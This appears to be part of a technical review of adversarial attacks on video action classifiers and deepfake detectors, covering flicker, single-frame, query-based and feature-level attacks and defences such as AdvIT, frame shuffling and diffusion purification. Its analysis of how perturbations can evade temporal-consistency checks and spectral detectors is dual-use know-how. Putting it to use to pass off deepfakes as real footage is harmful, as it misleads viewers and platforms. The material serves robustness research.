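Pony and colleagues mainly attacked I3D, which read 90 frames at once, so their flickering pattern had only 270 values to optimise. The attack minimises the sum of three terms: the mean squared offset, which they call thickness; the roughness penalty on changes between frames; and a classification loss. The classification loss reaches zero once some wrong label scores higher than the correct one by a chosen margin, after which the optimisation can go entirely towards making the flicker harder to see.

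With a separate pattern for each video, the attack fooled I3D on all of several hundred clips from Kinetics-400, a set of web videos covering 400 actions. The mean offset was about 1% of the pixel range, or 2.6 gray levels. The attack also fooled R(2+1)D, a 3D-convolutional network that reads 16 frames, on 93% of clips at about 6 gray levels.

There is a trade-off between thickness, the size of the offset, and roughness, how much the offset changes between frames. For one deliberately difficult clip of a juggler, minimising thickness alone gave a mean offset of 7.6 gray levels that changed by 12.3 from one frame to the next. Minimising roughness alone gave an offset of 19 gray levels that changed by only 5.6. Pony and colleagues judged the second pattern less noticeable, although its offset was two and a half times as large.

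A pattern that works on any video has to be far stronger than one made for a specific video. The next table gives the share of videos that I3D misclassified under such a universal pattern, at four budgets. It also shows two controls. In one, Pony and colleagues shuffled the pattern's values across frames and colour channels. In the other, they set each value at random to the pattern's highest or lowest level.

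| Budget, in gray levels | Optimised pattern | Same values, shuffled | Random extremes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 | 26.2% | 11.9% | 12.2% |
| 26 | 58.4% | 22.9% | 23.6% |
| 38 | 78.1% | 29.3% | 34.2% |
| 51 | 93.0% | 42.0% | 48.0% |

The arrangement of the values roughly doubles their effect, so the attack exploits the way the model combines frames and colours. Because both were shuffled at once, the effect of timing can't be separated from that of colour. But undesigned flicker of 51 gray levels already fools I3D on almost half the videos, so much of the attack's success comes from ordinary disruption. The transfer results call for the same caution. At the same 51-level budget, a pattern computed on R(2+1)D fooled R3D, a related network, on 74.6% of videos, but R3D's own pattern still fooled it on 57.6% after shuffling.

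Pony and colleagues also trained a universal pattern on random time shifts, much as Li and colleagues had. It succeeded on 83.1% of videos with a mean offset of about 46 gray levels. They then played their patterns through a colour-controlled light bulb, which they ran at about half brightness so that it could both brighten and dim, and calibrated its colours to the camera. In one example, the classifier changed its label for a person ironing to "drawing", but only after the model's 90-frame buffer had filled with flickering frames. The universal pattern was plainly visible in the room, and the evidence for both versions of the light bulb attack consists of example videos.

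### One altered frame

Ramesh Babu, Mousavi and colleagues (2025), in *Robustness Evaluation for Video Models with Reinforcement Learning*, credit Hwang and colleagues (2021) with finding that action classifiers are vulnerable to single-frame attacks. The sparse attack reached 59.7% with one frame in 40, which suggests that recurrent models are vulnerable to them too. Whether one frame can be enough depends mainly on how the model combines frames.

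If a model averages the scores of 16 frames, each between 0 and 1, altering one frame can change the result by at most 1/16, or about 0.06. Suppose a detector scores every frame of a fake at 0.8 and flags the clip if the average is 0.5 or above. Even an attacker who can force a frame's score down to 0 has to alter seven of the 16 frames to get the average below the threshold.

In models that mix frames before they compute a score, changing one frame can alter the features computed from the others. In C3D, each filter covers three consecutive time steps, and pooling layers halve the number of steps as the data move through the network. Based on the layout that Li and colleagues give, a change to the first of 16 frames can affect two time steps after the first convolution and all the remaining steps by the sixth of the eight convolutions. From there on, it can influence every feature that the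 network computes from the other 15 frames. In a transformer whose attention spans the whole clip, a single layer is enough for a change to spread this far. The clean frames therefore give no guaranteed protection, although whether a small change flips the label depends on the weights.

### Black-box searches for the frames that matter

A black-box attacker pays for information in queries, so restricting the attack to a few frames looks like an obvious saving. Wei, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Heuristic Black-box Adversarial Attacks on Video Recognition Models*, tested this with an attacker who sees only the model's top label and its probability. (Zhipeng Wei leads this paper. Xingxing Wei, who led the work on the sparse attack, is a co-author.)

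The search starts from a video that the model already gives a wrong label. Let p be the difference between that video and the one under attack, so that adding all of p fools the model. The attack then removes p from one frame at a time. If the model still gives a wrong label with high probability, perturbing that frame contributes little to fooling it. The attack ranks the frames by importance and removes the perturbation from the least important first, as long as the label stays wrong and the average change stays under a limit. It also restricts the perturbation to regions that stand out visually. The remaining perturbation defines a direction in pixel space, and the attacker measures how far the video must move in that direction before its label changes. The attack then tries small random changes to the direction to find which way shortens this distance, and repeats this step until the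 perturbation is small.

The table gives the median number of queries when any wrong label counts as a success. The baseline is the same attack without selection.

| Model and dataset | Baseline | Frames selected | Frames and regions selected |
|---|---|---|---|
| C3D, UCF-101 | 17,998 | 16,292 | 12,940 |
| LRCN, UCF-101 | 12,360 | 14,714 | 8,422 |
| C3D, HMDB-51 | 14,510 | 13,537 | 10,616 |
| LRCN, HMDB-51 | 18,655 | 15,370 | 13,312 |

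LRCN is a recurrent model, and HMDB-51 is another dataset of human actions. The paper claims that its method reduces queries by more than 28% on both datasets, but its figures for C3D on HMDB-51 show 26.8%. Most of the reduction comes from selecting regions. Choosing frames alone reduced queries by 7% to 18% in three cases and increased them by 19% in the fourth, because the ranking itself uses queries. The selection wasn't very sparse, since it still altered about 13 of C3D's 16 frames on UCF-101. In a tuning run on 30 videos without the limit on average change, the search reduced the number of altered frames to between two and three, and the mean change in the altered regions doubled to about 8 gray levels.

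So by 2019, the case for key frames was weaker in the black-box setting than in the white-box one. The 2025 attack by Ramesh Babu and colleagues replaces the fixed ranking with two policies trained by reinforcement learning, which tries actions and rewards those that help. One policy goes through the frames and decides whether to alter each one. The other picks a large patch of the frame and then a smaller patch inside it. Both are rewarded when the target model's confidence in the correct label drops. The frame policy is also rewarded for selecting few frames that still represent the video, and the patch policy for finding objects and movement. The attack then applies blur, noise or dead pixels at a fixed strength to the chosen patches, and repeats until the label changes. Finally, it removes any distortions that aren't needed for the misclassification.

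Ramesh Babu and colleagues tested the three distortions on four action classifiers and two datasets, which makes 24 combinations. In 22 of them, their attack needed fewer queries than AstFocus, a 2023 attack that also uses reinforcement learning. It often needed a few hundred, where AstFocus needed one to four thousand. It succeeded less often than AstFocus in 14 combinations and more often in eight. On TSM, for instance, it fooled the model on 83% to 90% of HMDB-51 videos, while AstFocus fooled it on 100%. In a separate comparison, the attack needed 110 queries with both policies together, 136 with the patch policy alone, and 149 with the frame policy alone.

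The query counts cover only test videos, but the policies also learn from the target model's outputs during training, so an attacker would need more queries than reported. The size of the perturbations is even harder to judge because the paper reports the mean change over all pixels, which stays low when a few pixels change completely, as with dead pixels. The mean changes for TSM and C3D on HMDB-51 are also identical to three decimals for all three distortions, which may be a copying error.

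### Pushing neighbouring frames apart

Many recent video systems are built on a foundation model, a large network that someone else has trained on broad data and released. In *From Pretrain to Pain*, Lu, Yu and colleagues (2025) asked whether an attacker with only that public model can fool systems built on it, without knowing their task or sending them any queries. The attack changes each pixel value by at most 8 gray levels, so that the features the public model computes for the attacked video differ as much as possible from those for the clean video.

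One of its three terms is a "temporal consistency loss". If z_t stands for the attacked features of frame t, the loss is the average of

1 − cos(z_t, z_(t+1))

over all pairs of neighbouring frames. The cosine is 1 when two sets of features point the same way, 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when they are opposite, so the loss runs from 0 to 2. The attack maximises it. The paper never writes "maximise" beside the combined objective, but its update rule moves the pixels up the gradient, and its stated aim is to break the continuity between frames. The effect is to push the features of neighbouring frames apart.

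The name could mislead a reader who expects a temporally coherent perturbation. The loss rewards temporal inconsistency in the features, and the perturbation can be any pixel pattern that produces it.

In tests by Lu and colleagues, the full attack sharply reduced the average precision of systems that locate actions within long videos. ActionFormer, which uses the public model unchanged, fell from 50.40 to 0.12. AdaTAD, whose developers had trained the public model further for the task, fell from 53.17 to 4.07. Results against chatbots that accept video were more mixed. On one set of questions, the attack flipped 61.39% of LLaVA-NeXT's correct answers, only slightly more than the 59.05% flipped by a standard attack on the same features. With the budget doubled to 16 gray levels, it flipped 48.8% of correct answers from Gemini 2.0 Flash and 33.3% from GPT-5 mini on action recognition.

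The temporal loss contributed little to the attack's success. Under the basic attack on features, precision averaged 9.93 across four systems that locate actions. Adding the temporal loss lowered it to 9.07. Adding instead a contrastive loss, which compares each clean frame's features with those of all the attacked frames, lowered it to 1.42, and using both lowered it to 1.23. On one of the four systems, precision was slightly higher with the temporal loss than without it. These results are weak evidence that directly breaking the similarity between neighbouring frames' features makes an attack much stronger, even though that similarity is a real regularity of video models.

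### What should carry over to deepfake detectors

None of these six papers tested a deepfake detector. The most similar attack tried on one is the universal perturbation of Neekhara and colleagues, which was the same in every frame and targeted frame-level detectors. The argument that the other mechanisms would transfer to deepfake detectors is based on how those detectors work.

| Mechanism | Where it should work | What could stop it |
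|---|---|---|
| Sparse, in early frames | Recurrent detectors with a verdict for every frame | The detector clears its memory at the start of a clip that the attacker cannot locate |
| Any time shift | Clip-level detectors of every type | Dependence on precise changes between frames |
| Flickering | Detectors that keep absolute colour | Colour normalisation in each frame |
| One frame | 3D-convolutional detectors and transformers | Frame sampling that misses the altered frame |
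| Black-box search | Detectors that return a score | Limits on queries, or an answer that gives only the label |
| Attack on public features | Detectors built on a public video model | Further training of that model |

A deepfake detector has only two classes, so an attack must make a fake register as "real". An action classifier with 101 labels can be wrong in 100 ways, and pushing the clip away from the correct label in any direction may be enough. Most of these attacks can follow the detector's score, which guides them toward "real". Random flicker and the attack on public features don't follow the score, and may just as well make a fake look more fake. Aiming for a specific label can take many more queries. In the key-frame search work by Wei and colleagues, the baseline attack on C3D needed a median of about 208,000 queries on UCF-101 to produce one particular wrong label, against 18,000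 for any wrong label. A good fake already resembles real footage, so evading a detector probably takes fewer queries than that targeted attack, but these figures don't show how many fewer.

The fixed threshold partly helps the attacker. An action classifier picks the class with the highest score, so lowering all the scores equally doesn't change its output, whereas a detector compares a single score with τ, so any drop brings a fake closer to evading detection. Operators who want few false alarms set τ high, which reduces the score change needed to pass off a fake as real and increases the change needed to frame a real video as fake.

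Face crops and frame sampling affect the mechanisms differently. A flickering perturbation is unaffected by where the detector places its crop or whether the crop jitters. Selecting regions, which gave the key-frame search most of its saving, helps less once the face fills the picture. A single altered frame may never reach the detector. If a platform takes 16 consecutive frames at random from a ten-second video with 250 frames, an altered frame in the middle falls inside the clip only 7% of the time. The attacker can alter every sixteenth frame so that one is always included, but then the perturbation has to work at any position in the clip, the same problem Li and colleagues faced.

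A repeating flicker pattern that isn't synchronised with a video can, on average, only add to the variation between frames. Let d be the change in a pixel's brightness between two frames of the original video and q the change that the pattern adds. The square of the combined change is d² + 2dq + q². The values of q add up to zero over a full cycle, so when the attacker doesn't control the alignment, the middle term averages out and leaves d² + q². The pattern therefore cannot cancel the fluctuation that a forgery method left behind. Against a detector that takes extra fluctuation as a sign of forgery, it seems better suited to making real footage look fake than to hiding a forgery. An attacker who has the finished fake can avoid this problem by fitting the pattern to that video.

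## Consistency over time as a defence, and attacks built to pass it

Two neighbouring frames of real footage show almost the same scene, so a model should treat them almost alike. A frame-by-frame attack perturbs each frame separately, so its perturbations may not be consistent with one another. A defender can therefore flag clips where the model treats neighbouring frames too differently. Alternatively, the defender can average or reorder the frames so that the perturbation cancels out or ends up in the wrong place.

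Mixing frames works as a defence only if the frames of a real video agree closely enough, perturbations vary from frame to frame, and mixing damages the perturbation more than the video. An attacker can break the second condition by choosing a perturbation that stays consistent across frames.

### Predicting a frame from its neighbours

*AdvIT* (Xiao, Deng and colleagues, 2019) introduced one of the first detectors based on consistency over time. To test frame t, AdvIT takes an earlier frame, estimates the optical flow between the two, adds small random errors to the flow, and moves the earlier frame's pixels along it. This gives a pseudo-frame, a prediction of how frame t should look. AdvIT then runs the model on both the pseudo-frame and frame t, and flags frame t if the two outputs differ too much. Using several earlier frames gives several predictions to compare.

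How AdvIT measures the difference depends on the model's task. For an object detector, it checks how well the boxes found in the two frames overlap. For an action classifier, it builds a whole clip of pseudo-frames and compares the class probabilities with those for the original clip.

AdvIT's use of model outputs rather than pixels matters because its pseudo-frames match the actual frames only roughly. They differed by a root mean square of 0.045 to 0.13. If pixels run from 0 to 1, as seems likely from these figures, that is 11 to 33 gray levels, a larger change than most attackers need to make. The error was also almost the same whether the earlier frames were clean or attacked, so comparing pixels would probably have missed the attack. AdvIT works because a small adversarial perturbation changes the model's output a lot, while a larger but ordinary prediction error changes it little.

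AdvIT detected attacks computed independently for each frame with an AUC of 97% to 100% on three tasks: labelling every pixel, estimating human poses and detecting objects. The AUC stayed in this range even when the attacker had also altered the earlier frames. Larger perturbations were harder to catch in object detection, where the AUC with one earlier frame fell from 98.3% at 2 gray levels to 83.5% at 32. Using five earlier frames raised the AUC at 32 gray levels to about 95%.

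Xiao and colleagues also report that an adaptive attack left the detection rate almost unchanged. The attack used expectation over transformation (EOT), which here meant averaging the gradient over many random draws of the errors the defence adds to the flow.

### When the attacker controls every frame

The adaptive attack perturbs frame t to fool the model on both that frame and the pseudo-frames. Its objective keeps the earlier frames fixed, so the attacker can influence a pseudo-frame only by distorting the flow estimate, which rearranges pixels but cannot recolour them. Someone who uploads a deepfake can also alter the earlier frames.

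Let W be the operation that moves frame t−1 along the flow. The difference between the attacked frame and its prediction is then

(x_t + δ_t) − W(x_(t−1) + δ_(t−1)) = (x_t − W x_(t−1)) + (δ_t − W δ_(t−1)).

The bracket with the x terms is the ordinary prediction error, which clean video has too. The bracket with the δ terms is what the attack adds, and it vanishes when δ_t = W δ_(t−1), the condition for a perturbation that is coherent along the motion. The pseudo-frame then inherits the pattern. The model then makes a similar mistake on both frames, and the check finds agreement. (The formula treats the flow as fixed, although the perturbation can shift the estimate a little. Areas that the movement has just uncovered have no earlier pattern to inherit.)

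AdvIT's random errors would shift the inherited pattern slightly, so the attacker would need a pattern that still works after small shifts. Neekhara and colleagues fooled frame-level deepfake detectors with such patterns, though these added more distortion.

In *Coherent adversarial deepfake video generation*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2023) built a temporal consistency check that caught existing adversarial deepfakes, and then an attack meant to pass it. The earlier attacks were not designed to be consistent over time, so the check's success against them doesn't show that it would catch attacks that are. The new attack was built to pass this particular check, and a different one might still catch it.

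*PAT* describes a check that labels each frame separately and flags any frame whose label differs from its neighbours'. An attack that changes the label of every frame in a fake video from "fake" to "real" passes this check, even if the perturbations are unrelated from frame to frame. With only two possible labels, agreement between frames is weak evidence that nobody has tampered with them. By contrast, AdvIT can compare thousands of outputs when the model labels every pixel.

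Detecting an attack also doesn't recover the clip's correct label. Lo and Patel (2020), in *Defending Against Multiple and Unforeseen Adversarial Videos*, point out that AdvIT offers no defence for a video after flagging it. They contrast it with work by Jia and colleagues, who rebuilt altered frames from clean neighbours and then removed noise, but tested this only against black-box attacks. Rebuilding requires clean neighbouring frames, which remain after a sparse attack but not after one that perturbs the whole clip.

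A platform could treat every flagged clip as suspicious. That would discourage evasion but make it easier to discredit real footage, since anyone could get it flagged by adding a perturbation that is inconsistent from frame to frame.

### Putting the frames in a different order

A defence that shuffles frames doesn't have to detect whether a clip is under attack. In *Temporal Shuffling for Defending Deep Action Recognition Models against Adversarial Attacks*, Hwang, Zhang and colleagues (2021) first showed that action classifiers depend little on the order of frames. They took 1,900 videos that four 3D-convolutional classifiers all labelled correctly and replaced all the frames in each video with copies of a single frame. The classifiers still labelled 62.3% to 69.4% of these motionless clips correctly.

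The perturbations were much more sensitive to frame order. With a budget of 4 gray levels, I-FGSM (FGSM repeated in small steps) reduced accuracy to between 0.3% and 8.3%. Shuffling the attacked frames brought three of the four classifiers back above 50%. The table gives accuracy after I-FGSM and three variations on it, so lower figures mean a stronger attack.

| Classifier | Whole-clip attack | Frames perturbed one at a time | Same perturbation in every frame | Whole-clip attack, then one attacked frame copied throughout |
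|---|---|---|---|---|
| I3D | 0.3% | 1.0% | 17.9% | 61.1% |
| SlowFast | 2.3% | 5.7% | 27.5% | 60.4% |
| ir-CSN | 8.3% | 11.8% | 26.6% | 52.9% |
| X3D | 1.8% | 2.4% | 8.3% | 45.9% |

In the last column, the perturbation still lies on the picture it was made for, but nearly all the copies are at the wrong position in the clip. I3D and SlowFast then come within nine points of their accuracy on clean motionless clips. A perturbation's effect therefore depends heavily on its position, consistent with the low correlations Li and colleagues found when they moved a frame through C3D's 16 positions.

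The second column shows whether the perturbations have to be optimised together. Hwang and colleagues computed each frame's perturbation with the other frames left clean, then combined the results. The gradient still came from the clip's score, so this isn't quite a frame-by-frame attack. Accuracy rose by less than four points on every classifier, so joint optimisation added little when there was no defence.

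A constant perturbation was weaker, but it still fooled every classifier on more than 70% of videos. It is also the obvious attack on this defence, because reordering identical perturbations has no effect. Hwang and colleagues didn't test the defence against it.

The finished defence moves short groups of frames by a limited distance, classifies ten shuffled versions of the clip and combines the results. Under I-FGSM, it kept accuracy at 94.1% for I3D, 89.1% for SlowFast and 70.3% for ir-CSN, but only 37.6% for X3D. On ir-CSN and X3D, a perturbation keeps much of its effect when it moves to a nearby frame. These results somewhat overstate the defence's strength, because the researchers chose the shuffling distance and group size for each classifier partly by accuracy under the same attack.

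Hwang and colleagues also tried an adaptive attack with EOT, under which accuracy was 97.6% for I3D and 94.8% for SlowFast. They suggest that there are too many possible orders for EOT to cover. But accuracy was lower under the attack that ignored shuffling. An attacker who knows the defence can always use that simpler attack, so a sound adaptive test shouldn't produce higher accuracy. The EOT attack was also weaker with no defence, leaving I3D at 5.5% accuracy, compared with 0.3% under I-FGSM. The most likely explanation is that the adaptive attack was poor.

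### Why later tests of shuffling disagree

Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *VideoPure*, tested shuffling again while evaluating their own defence, using two classifiers, two datasets and a perturbation budget of 4 gray levels. Accuracy stayed at 74–86% when PGD did not account for the shuffling. They then used backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA), which runs the defence normally to get the model's output but replaces it with a simpler function when computing the gradient. Accuracy fell to 4–13%. Adding EOT to average over random orders lowered it to 3–6%.

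Shuffling also failed against temporal translation (TT), an attack that was not designed to counter it. TT combines gradients from copies of the clip shifted in time, and it left accuracy between 4% and 13%. Keeping the shuffling secret would therefore give a platform little protection from this attack.

The most recent and broadest test is *VCR-Bench* (Plinskiy, Gushchin and colleagues, 2026), an open benchmark with 30 video classifiers, 14 attacks and 10 defences. Its main experiments use 100 videos from Kinetics-400 and limit white-box attacks to changes of up to 8 gray levels. Under I-FGSM, average accuracy was 5.2% with no defence, 5.3% with shuffling and 3.8% with a temporal median, which replaces each pixel with the middle of its values in neighbouring frames. Rotating the picture worked best of the six defences in the results, but accuracy reached only 14.0%.

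Plinskiy and colleagues report that they used adaptive attacks when a defence was differentiable or they could approximate it, and that they marked the other cases as non-adaptive. Their table of defences has no such marks. A gradient can pass through shuffling, which only reorders frames, and through a median, which passes it to the frame that supplied the middle value. The attacks on both defences were therefore probably adaptive. Shuffling recovered much of the accuracy in the earlier tests but failed almost completely in this one, which also fits an adaptive attack better than one that ignored the defence.

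| Test of shuffling | Budget | Attack ignores shuffling | Attack takes shuffling into account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hwang and colleagues, SlowFast | 4 | 89.1% | 94.8% |
| Jiang and colleagues, SlowFast on Kinetics-400 | 4 | 80.0% | 3.0% |
| Plinskiy and colleagues, average over classifiers | 8 | not in the table | 5.3%, probably adaptive |

The VCR-Bench figure could be lower partly because the budget is twice as large and the starting accuracy was lower. The 19 classifiers with published results averaged about 71% before any attack, whereas the other two teams used only videos that their models labelled correctly. Jiang and colleagues kept the classifier, videos and budget the same and changed only the attack. Their comparison alone shows that testing with an attack that ignores the defence can make shuffling look effective when it isn't.

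If the detector is linear, a random frame order presents the attacker with the same problem as an unknown starting frame, so the best perturbation is again constant across frames. The actual defence moves frames only a limited distance, so the perturbation needs to stay roughly constant only over that distance. This constraint weakens the attack somewhat, as the weaker results for constant perturbations on unshuffled clips illustrate.

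The same reasoning applies to the temporal median. It removes a change that appears in only one of three frames, but where the scene is still, it keeps a change that appears in all three. The drop in accuracy from 5.2% to 3.8% may have occurred because the median makes videos harder to classify, so it doesn't prove that the filter helped the attacker. The median also reduced accuracy, from 67.0% to 61.8%, under a much weaker attack that bends the picture slightly.

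### Cleaning the clip with a generative model

VideoPure, a defence proposed by Jiang and colleagues, uses a diffusion model, a network that generates video by removing noise step by step. The defence adds noise to an attacked clip to mask the perturbation, and the model, which was trained on clean video, then restores a plausible version of the scene. The noise must be strong enough to mask the perturbation without destroying the content.

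VideoPure adapts this to video in three ways. When it adds noise, it predicts the noise for the first frame and copies it to every other frame. While removing the noise, it pushes each frame's compressed representation away from the attacked original and uses optical flow to keep neighbouring frames consistent. It also classifies seven intermediate versions of the clip and takes a vote.

The table gives accuracy with VideoPure at a budget of 4 gray levels. NL is a classifier that compares distant parts of the clip directly. Each test used about 100 videos.

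| Classifier and dataset | No attack | PGD, ignoring the defence | PGD with BPDA | TT, ignoring the defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NL, UCF-101 | 96% | 94.1% | 100% | 55.4% |
| SlowFast, UCF-101 | 98% | 75.2% | 90.1% | 68.3% |
| NL, Kinetics-400 | 91% | 90.0% | 98.0% | 61.0% |
| SlowFast, Kinetics-400 | 93% | 82.0% | 91.0% | 66.0% |

As with the EOT test of shuffling, the adaptive attack, which takes the defence into account, does worse than the one that ignores it. For NL, accuracy is higher under the adaptive attack than with no attack, probably because BPDA's approximate gradients pointed the wrong way. Jiang and colleagues designed the voting and the optimisation to have a similar effect, by trapping an attack in a local optimum. Such defences often fail once someone finds a better way to estimate the gradient.

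In the same tests, a simpler diffusion defence lost accuracy as the attacks got stronger, as one would expect. With NL on UCF-101, it scored 88.2% under PGD, 72.3% with BPDA and 39.6% with both BPDA and EOT. VideoPure scored 97.0% under that last attack.

The fairest estimate of VideoPure's robustness is its lowest accuracy under any attack tried, which is at most 55% to 66%, depending on the classifier and dataset. The low end comes from TT, which does not take the defence into account. For SlowFast on UCF-101, the lowest figure, 63.4%, comes from Diffattack, an adaptive attack designed for diffusion-based defences. These accuracies are still far above the undefended classifiers' 4% to 12% under PGD or TT. VCR-Bench includes VideoPure among its ten defences but omits it from its published table of defence results, so the table provides no independent check.

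### Direct evidence that consistent perturbations last

The clearest measurements of temporal consistency come from work on protecting personal videos. Huang, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Delving into the Temporal Challenges of Unified Video Protection*, add perturbations to someone's videos so that generative models can't use them to imitate that person. Their method, TC-UAP, attacks a video encoder (the network that compresses footage before a generator works with it) rather than a detector. It tries to move the encoder's output as far as possible in any direction, not across a threshold.

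In this setting, the person filtering the video is trying to defeat the protection. Huang and colleagues applied seven temporal operations, including averaging two or five frames, replacing a frame with the average of its neighbours, and dropping 30% of frames and filling the gaps with copies. They then measured how much of the disruption to the encoder's output remained. When the perturbations were unrelated from frame to frame, almost none of the disruption survived any of the seven operations. The more similar the perturbations in neighbouring frames were, the more disruption survived.

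The loss is greater than expected from the earlier arithmetic. Averaging two unrelated patterns leaves about 70% of their typical size, and dropping some frames and copying others doesn't shrink the pattern. The pattern must also lose its effect because it ends up in the wrong place or misaligned with neighbouring frames, much as in the shuffling experiments.

TC-UAP learns a nine-frame pattern for each person and repeats it throughout the video. Each frame of the pattern is the average of all the pattern frames before it, plus a part that can vary freely. Training also favours patterns that still disrupt the encoder after pairs of frames are averaged. The perturbation limit is 0.1, or about 25 gray levels if pixels run from 0 to 1, which is much larger than in most attacks on classifiers.

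The next table compares TC-UAP with PGD optimised on each whole video, and with a version of TC-UAP whose pattern frames could vary independently. Huang and colleagues trained a generator on the protected videos and measured how closely the faces it produced resembled the person, so lower similarity means better protection. Without protection, the similarity was 0.623.

| Perturbation | Before filtering | After box filter | After Gaussian filter | After low-pass filter |
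|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD on each video | 0.001 | 0.463 | 0.469 | 0.503 |
| TC-UAP, frames independent | 0.010 | 0.224 | 0.313 | 0.300 |
| TC-UAP | 0.160 | 0.136 | 0.111 | 0.097 |

PGD on the whole video gave the best protection before filtering and the worst afterwards. So computing a perturbation over the whole clip doesn't make the perturbation consistent over time. Unless the objective favours steady patterns, the optimisation produces whatever variation over time works best on the unfiltered clip.

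Making a perturbation completely consistent can also weaken it. When Huang and colleagues repeated a single pattern frame throughout each video, it mainly disrupted the early part and left the later frames recognisable. That pattern had to work on videos it wasn't trained on, so a constant perturbation made for one clip might still work. All three filters in the table smooth the video over time, and TC-UAP was trained on a simple form of smoothing, so the results are weak evidence about defences that look at differences between frames.

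TC-UAP's pattern stays at fixed pixel positions, so defences that average pixels in place across frames preserve it. AdvIT follows motion. When a face moves, AdvIT moves the fixed pattern with it, and the prediction no longer matches the next frame. A perturbation that travels with the face would pass AdvIT more easily, but averaging in place would smear it. Against both defences, an attacker would do best with a smooth pattern, which changes little when it shifts by a few pixels, or with footage in which little moves.

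### What mixing frames would cost a deepfake detector

Action classifiers can tolerate shuffled frames because the background and objects often reveal the action. Hwang and colleagues tested simple artificial videos in which only the direction of motion determined the label. After the frames were completely shuffled, a classifier labelled 28.7% of the videos correctly, compared with 12.5% expected from guessing.

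Clip-level deepfake detectors may resemble this case more closely, because some of the traces they use are small fluctuations between frames. Shuffling scrambles those fluctuations, and averaging frames weakens the fastest of them. Shuffling would not affect a frame-level detector that averages its scores.

Purification passes every clip through a generative model, so a detector trained to recognise generated video might flag genuine footage as fake. It might also remove the flaws that would have exposed a fake. Jiang and colleagues measured accuracy only on recognising human actions, where a purified video must show the same activity but need not preserve traces of how it was made. Before using any of these defences, an operator would need to measure the detector's AUC and false-alarm rate on unattacked clips that have gone through the same processing.

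## Attacks on the motion cues of deepfake detectors

Some clip-level detectors treat fast fluctuations as a sign of forgery. Averaging frames weakens these fluctuations, so a defender who does it loses some of that evidence. Someone posting a fake could also weaken them on purpose, by changing how strongly each part of the face varies at different speeds without changing the timing of the variation.

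### Amplitude and phase in a blink

Take the average brightness b(t) of a small patch of the face in each of T frames. The Fourier transform rewrites this series as a constant plus waves of different speeds:

b(t) = A_0 + A_1 cos(2πt/T + φ_1) + A_2 cos(4πt/T + φ_2) + …

Wave k completes k cycles during the clip. Its amplitude A_k is its strength, and its phase φ_k determines when it peaks. The list of amplitudes is called the temporal amplitude spectrum.

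Suppose the patch covers an eye for eight frames at 25 frames per second. The eyelid is brighter than the eye, so a blink raises the brightness for three frames. The forgery method also leaves a faint flicker that adds one gray level in one frame and subtracts one in the next.

| Frame | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blink alone | 100 | 100 | 106 | 112 | 106 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
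| Blink and flicker | 101 | 99 | 107 | 111 | 107 | 99 | 101 | 99 |

The mean is 103, and four waves account for the rest:

| Cycles per second | Amplitude from the blink | Amplitude from the flicker |
|---|---|---|
| 3.1 | 5.1 | 0 |
| 6.3 | 3.0 | 0 |
| 9.4 | 0.9 | 0 |
| 12.5 | 0 | 1.0 |

The blink's three waves all peak in frame 4, where together they add 9 to the mean and give the blink its full height of 112. If the person blinks one frame later, the phases change and the blink's amplitudes stay the same. A detector that reads only amplitudes therefore can't tell when the blink happened, but it can find the flicker in the last row. (Real footage has noise at every frequency, so the separation is never this clean.)

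An attacker who sets the fastest wave's amplitude to zero removes the flicker and leaves the blink unchanged, while shifting the patch's brightness by only one gray level in any frame. Halving the slowest wave also preserves every phase, but it lowers the blink's peak from 112 to 109.4 and brightens the last frame from 100 to 102.6. Gu and colleagues acknowledge that preserving phase doesn't guarantee that the motion looks the same.

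### How a detector comes to depend on amplitude

Some detectors compute the amplitude spectrum explicitly. *Beyond Spatial Frequency* proposes one called PTFD, which subtracts a smoothed copy of each frame from the frame itself, computes the amplitudes at every pixel over 32 frames, and discards the phase. PTFD combines these amplitudes with features from an ordinary 3D-convolutional network.

Other detectors can learn something similar without a Fourier transform. A filter that subtracts each frame from the next doubles the alternating flicker in the example and shrinks the slowest wave to about 77% of its size. If later layers keep only the magnitude of the result and average it over time, they discard the timing and leave a rough measure of fast variation.

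In a May 2026 preprint, Gu and colleagues tested how far nine clip-level detectors depend on such measures. They suppressed selected bands of temporal frequencies and recomputed the AUC, which fell by up to 41.2% for recurrent detectors, 36.8% for convolutional ones and 30.6% for transformers. Elsewhere they write differences in AUC points as per cent, so these figures are probably points too. The sensitive detectors included networks that were not designed to analyse frequencies.

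Spatial phase measures movement more directly than the temporal phase in the blink example. Prashnani, Goebel and Manjunath (2022), in *Generalizable Deepfake Detection with Phase-Based Motion Analysis*, split each frame into patterns of different widths and orientations. When part of the picture moves sideways, these patterns shift, which changes their phase from one frame to the next. Their detector, PhaseForensics, learns from those changes around the lips and reached an AUC of 91.2% on the face-swap dataset Celeb-DF v2, against 86.9% for a recent competitor. Prashnani and colleagues also report better resistance to black-box attacks, which they attribute to discarding the finest spatial detail. A white-box attacker could still target the coarser detail that the detector keeps. Because spatial phase describes position within a frame rather than timing, these results don't show whether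 temporal phase is safe to rely on.

### Four spectral attacks

With 16 frames at 25 frames per second, a detector can distinguish eight frequencies above zero, from about 1.6 to 12.5 cycles per second, so a notch filter that removes just one takes out an eighth of them. Gu and colleagues built four attacks that change the amplitudes of these frequencies, keep their phases, and turn the result back into frames. Each attack draws its settings at random, without using the detector.

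The next table gives AUC in per cent, averaged over six datasets that the detectors had not been trained on. Before any attack, the nine detectors' averages ranged from 77.4 to 91.7, and SpInShield, the same team's proposed defence, averaged 93.3. The last column shows the typical change per pixel, converted from the paper's signal-to-noise ratios.

| Attack | Effect on the amplitudes | Nine detectors | SpInShield | Typical change, in gray levels |
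|---|---|---|---|---|
| Band masking | Suppresses randomly placed bands | 61.2–69.1 | 89.4 | 1.2 |
| Narrow notch | Weakens one small region | 63.2–71.4 | 90.5 | 0.5 |
| Spectral tilt | Strengthens some speeds relative to others | 58.6–66.6 | 88.5 | 0.4 |
| Amplitude noise | Scales each frequency by a random factor | 56.1–63.5 | 87.4 | 0.5 |

SpInShield had an average AUC of 88.9 across the four attacks, while the best of the nine other detectors, the recurrent detector SLF, averaged 67.6. DFD-FCG, which adapts a large pretrained model to faces, had the highest AUC of the nine before the attacks but averaged only 65.5 under them.

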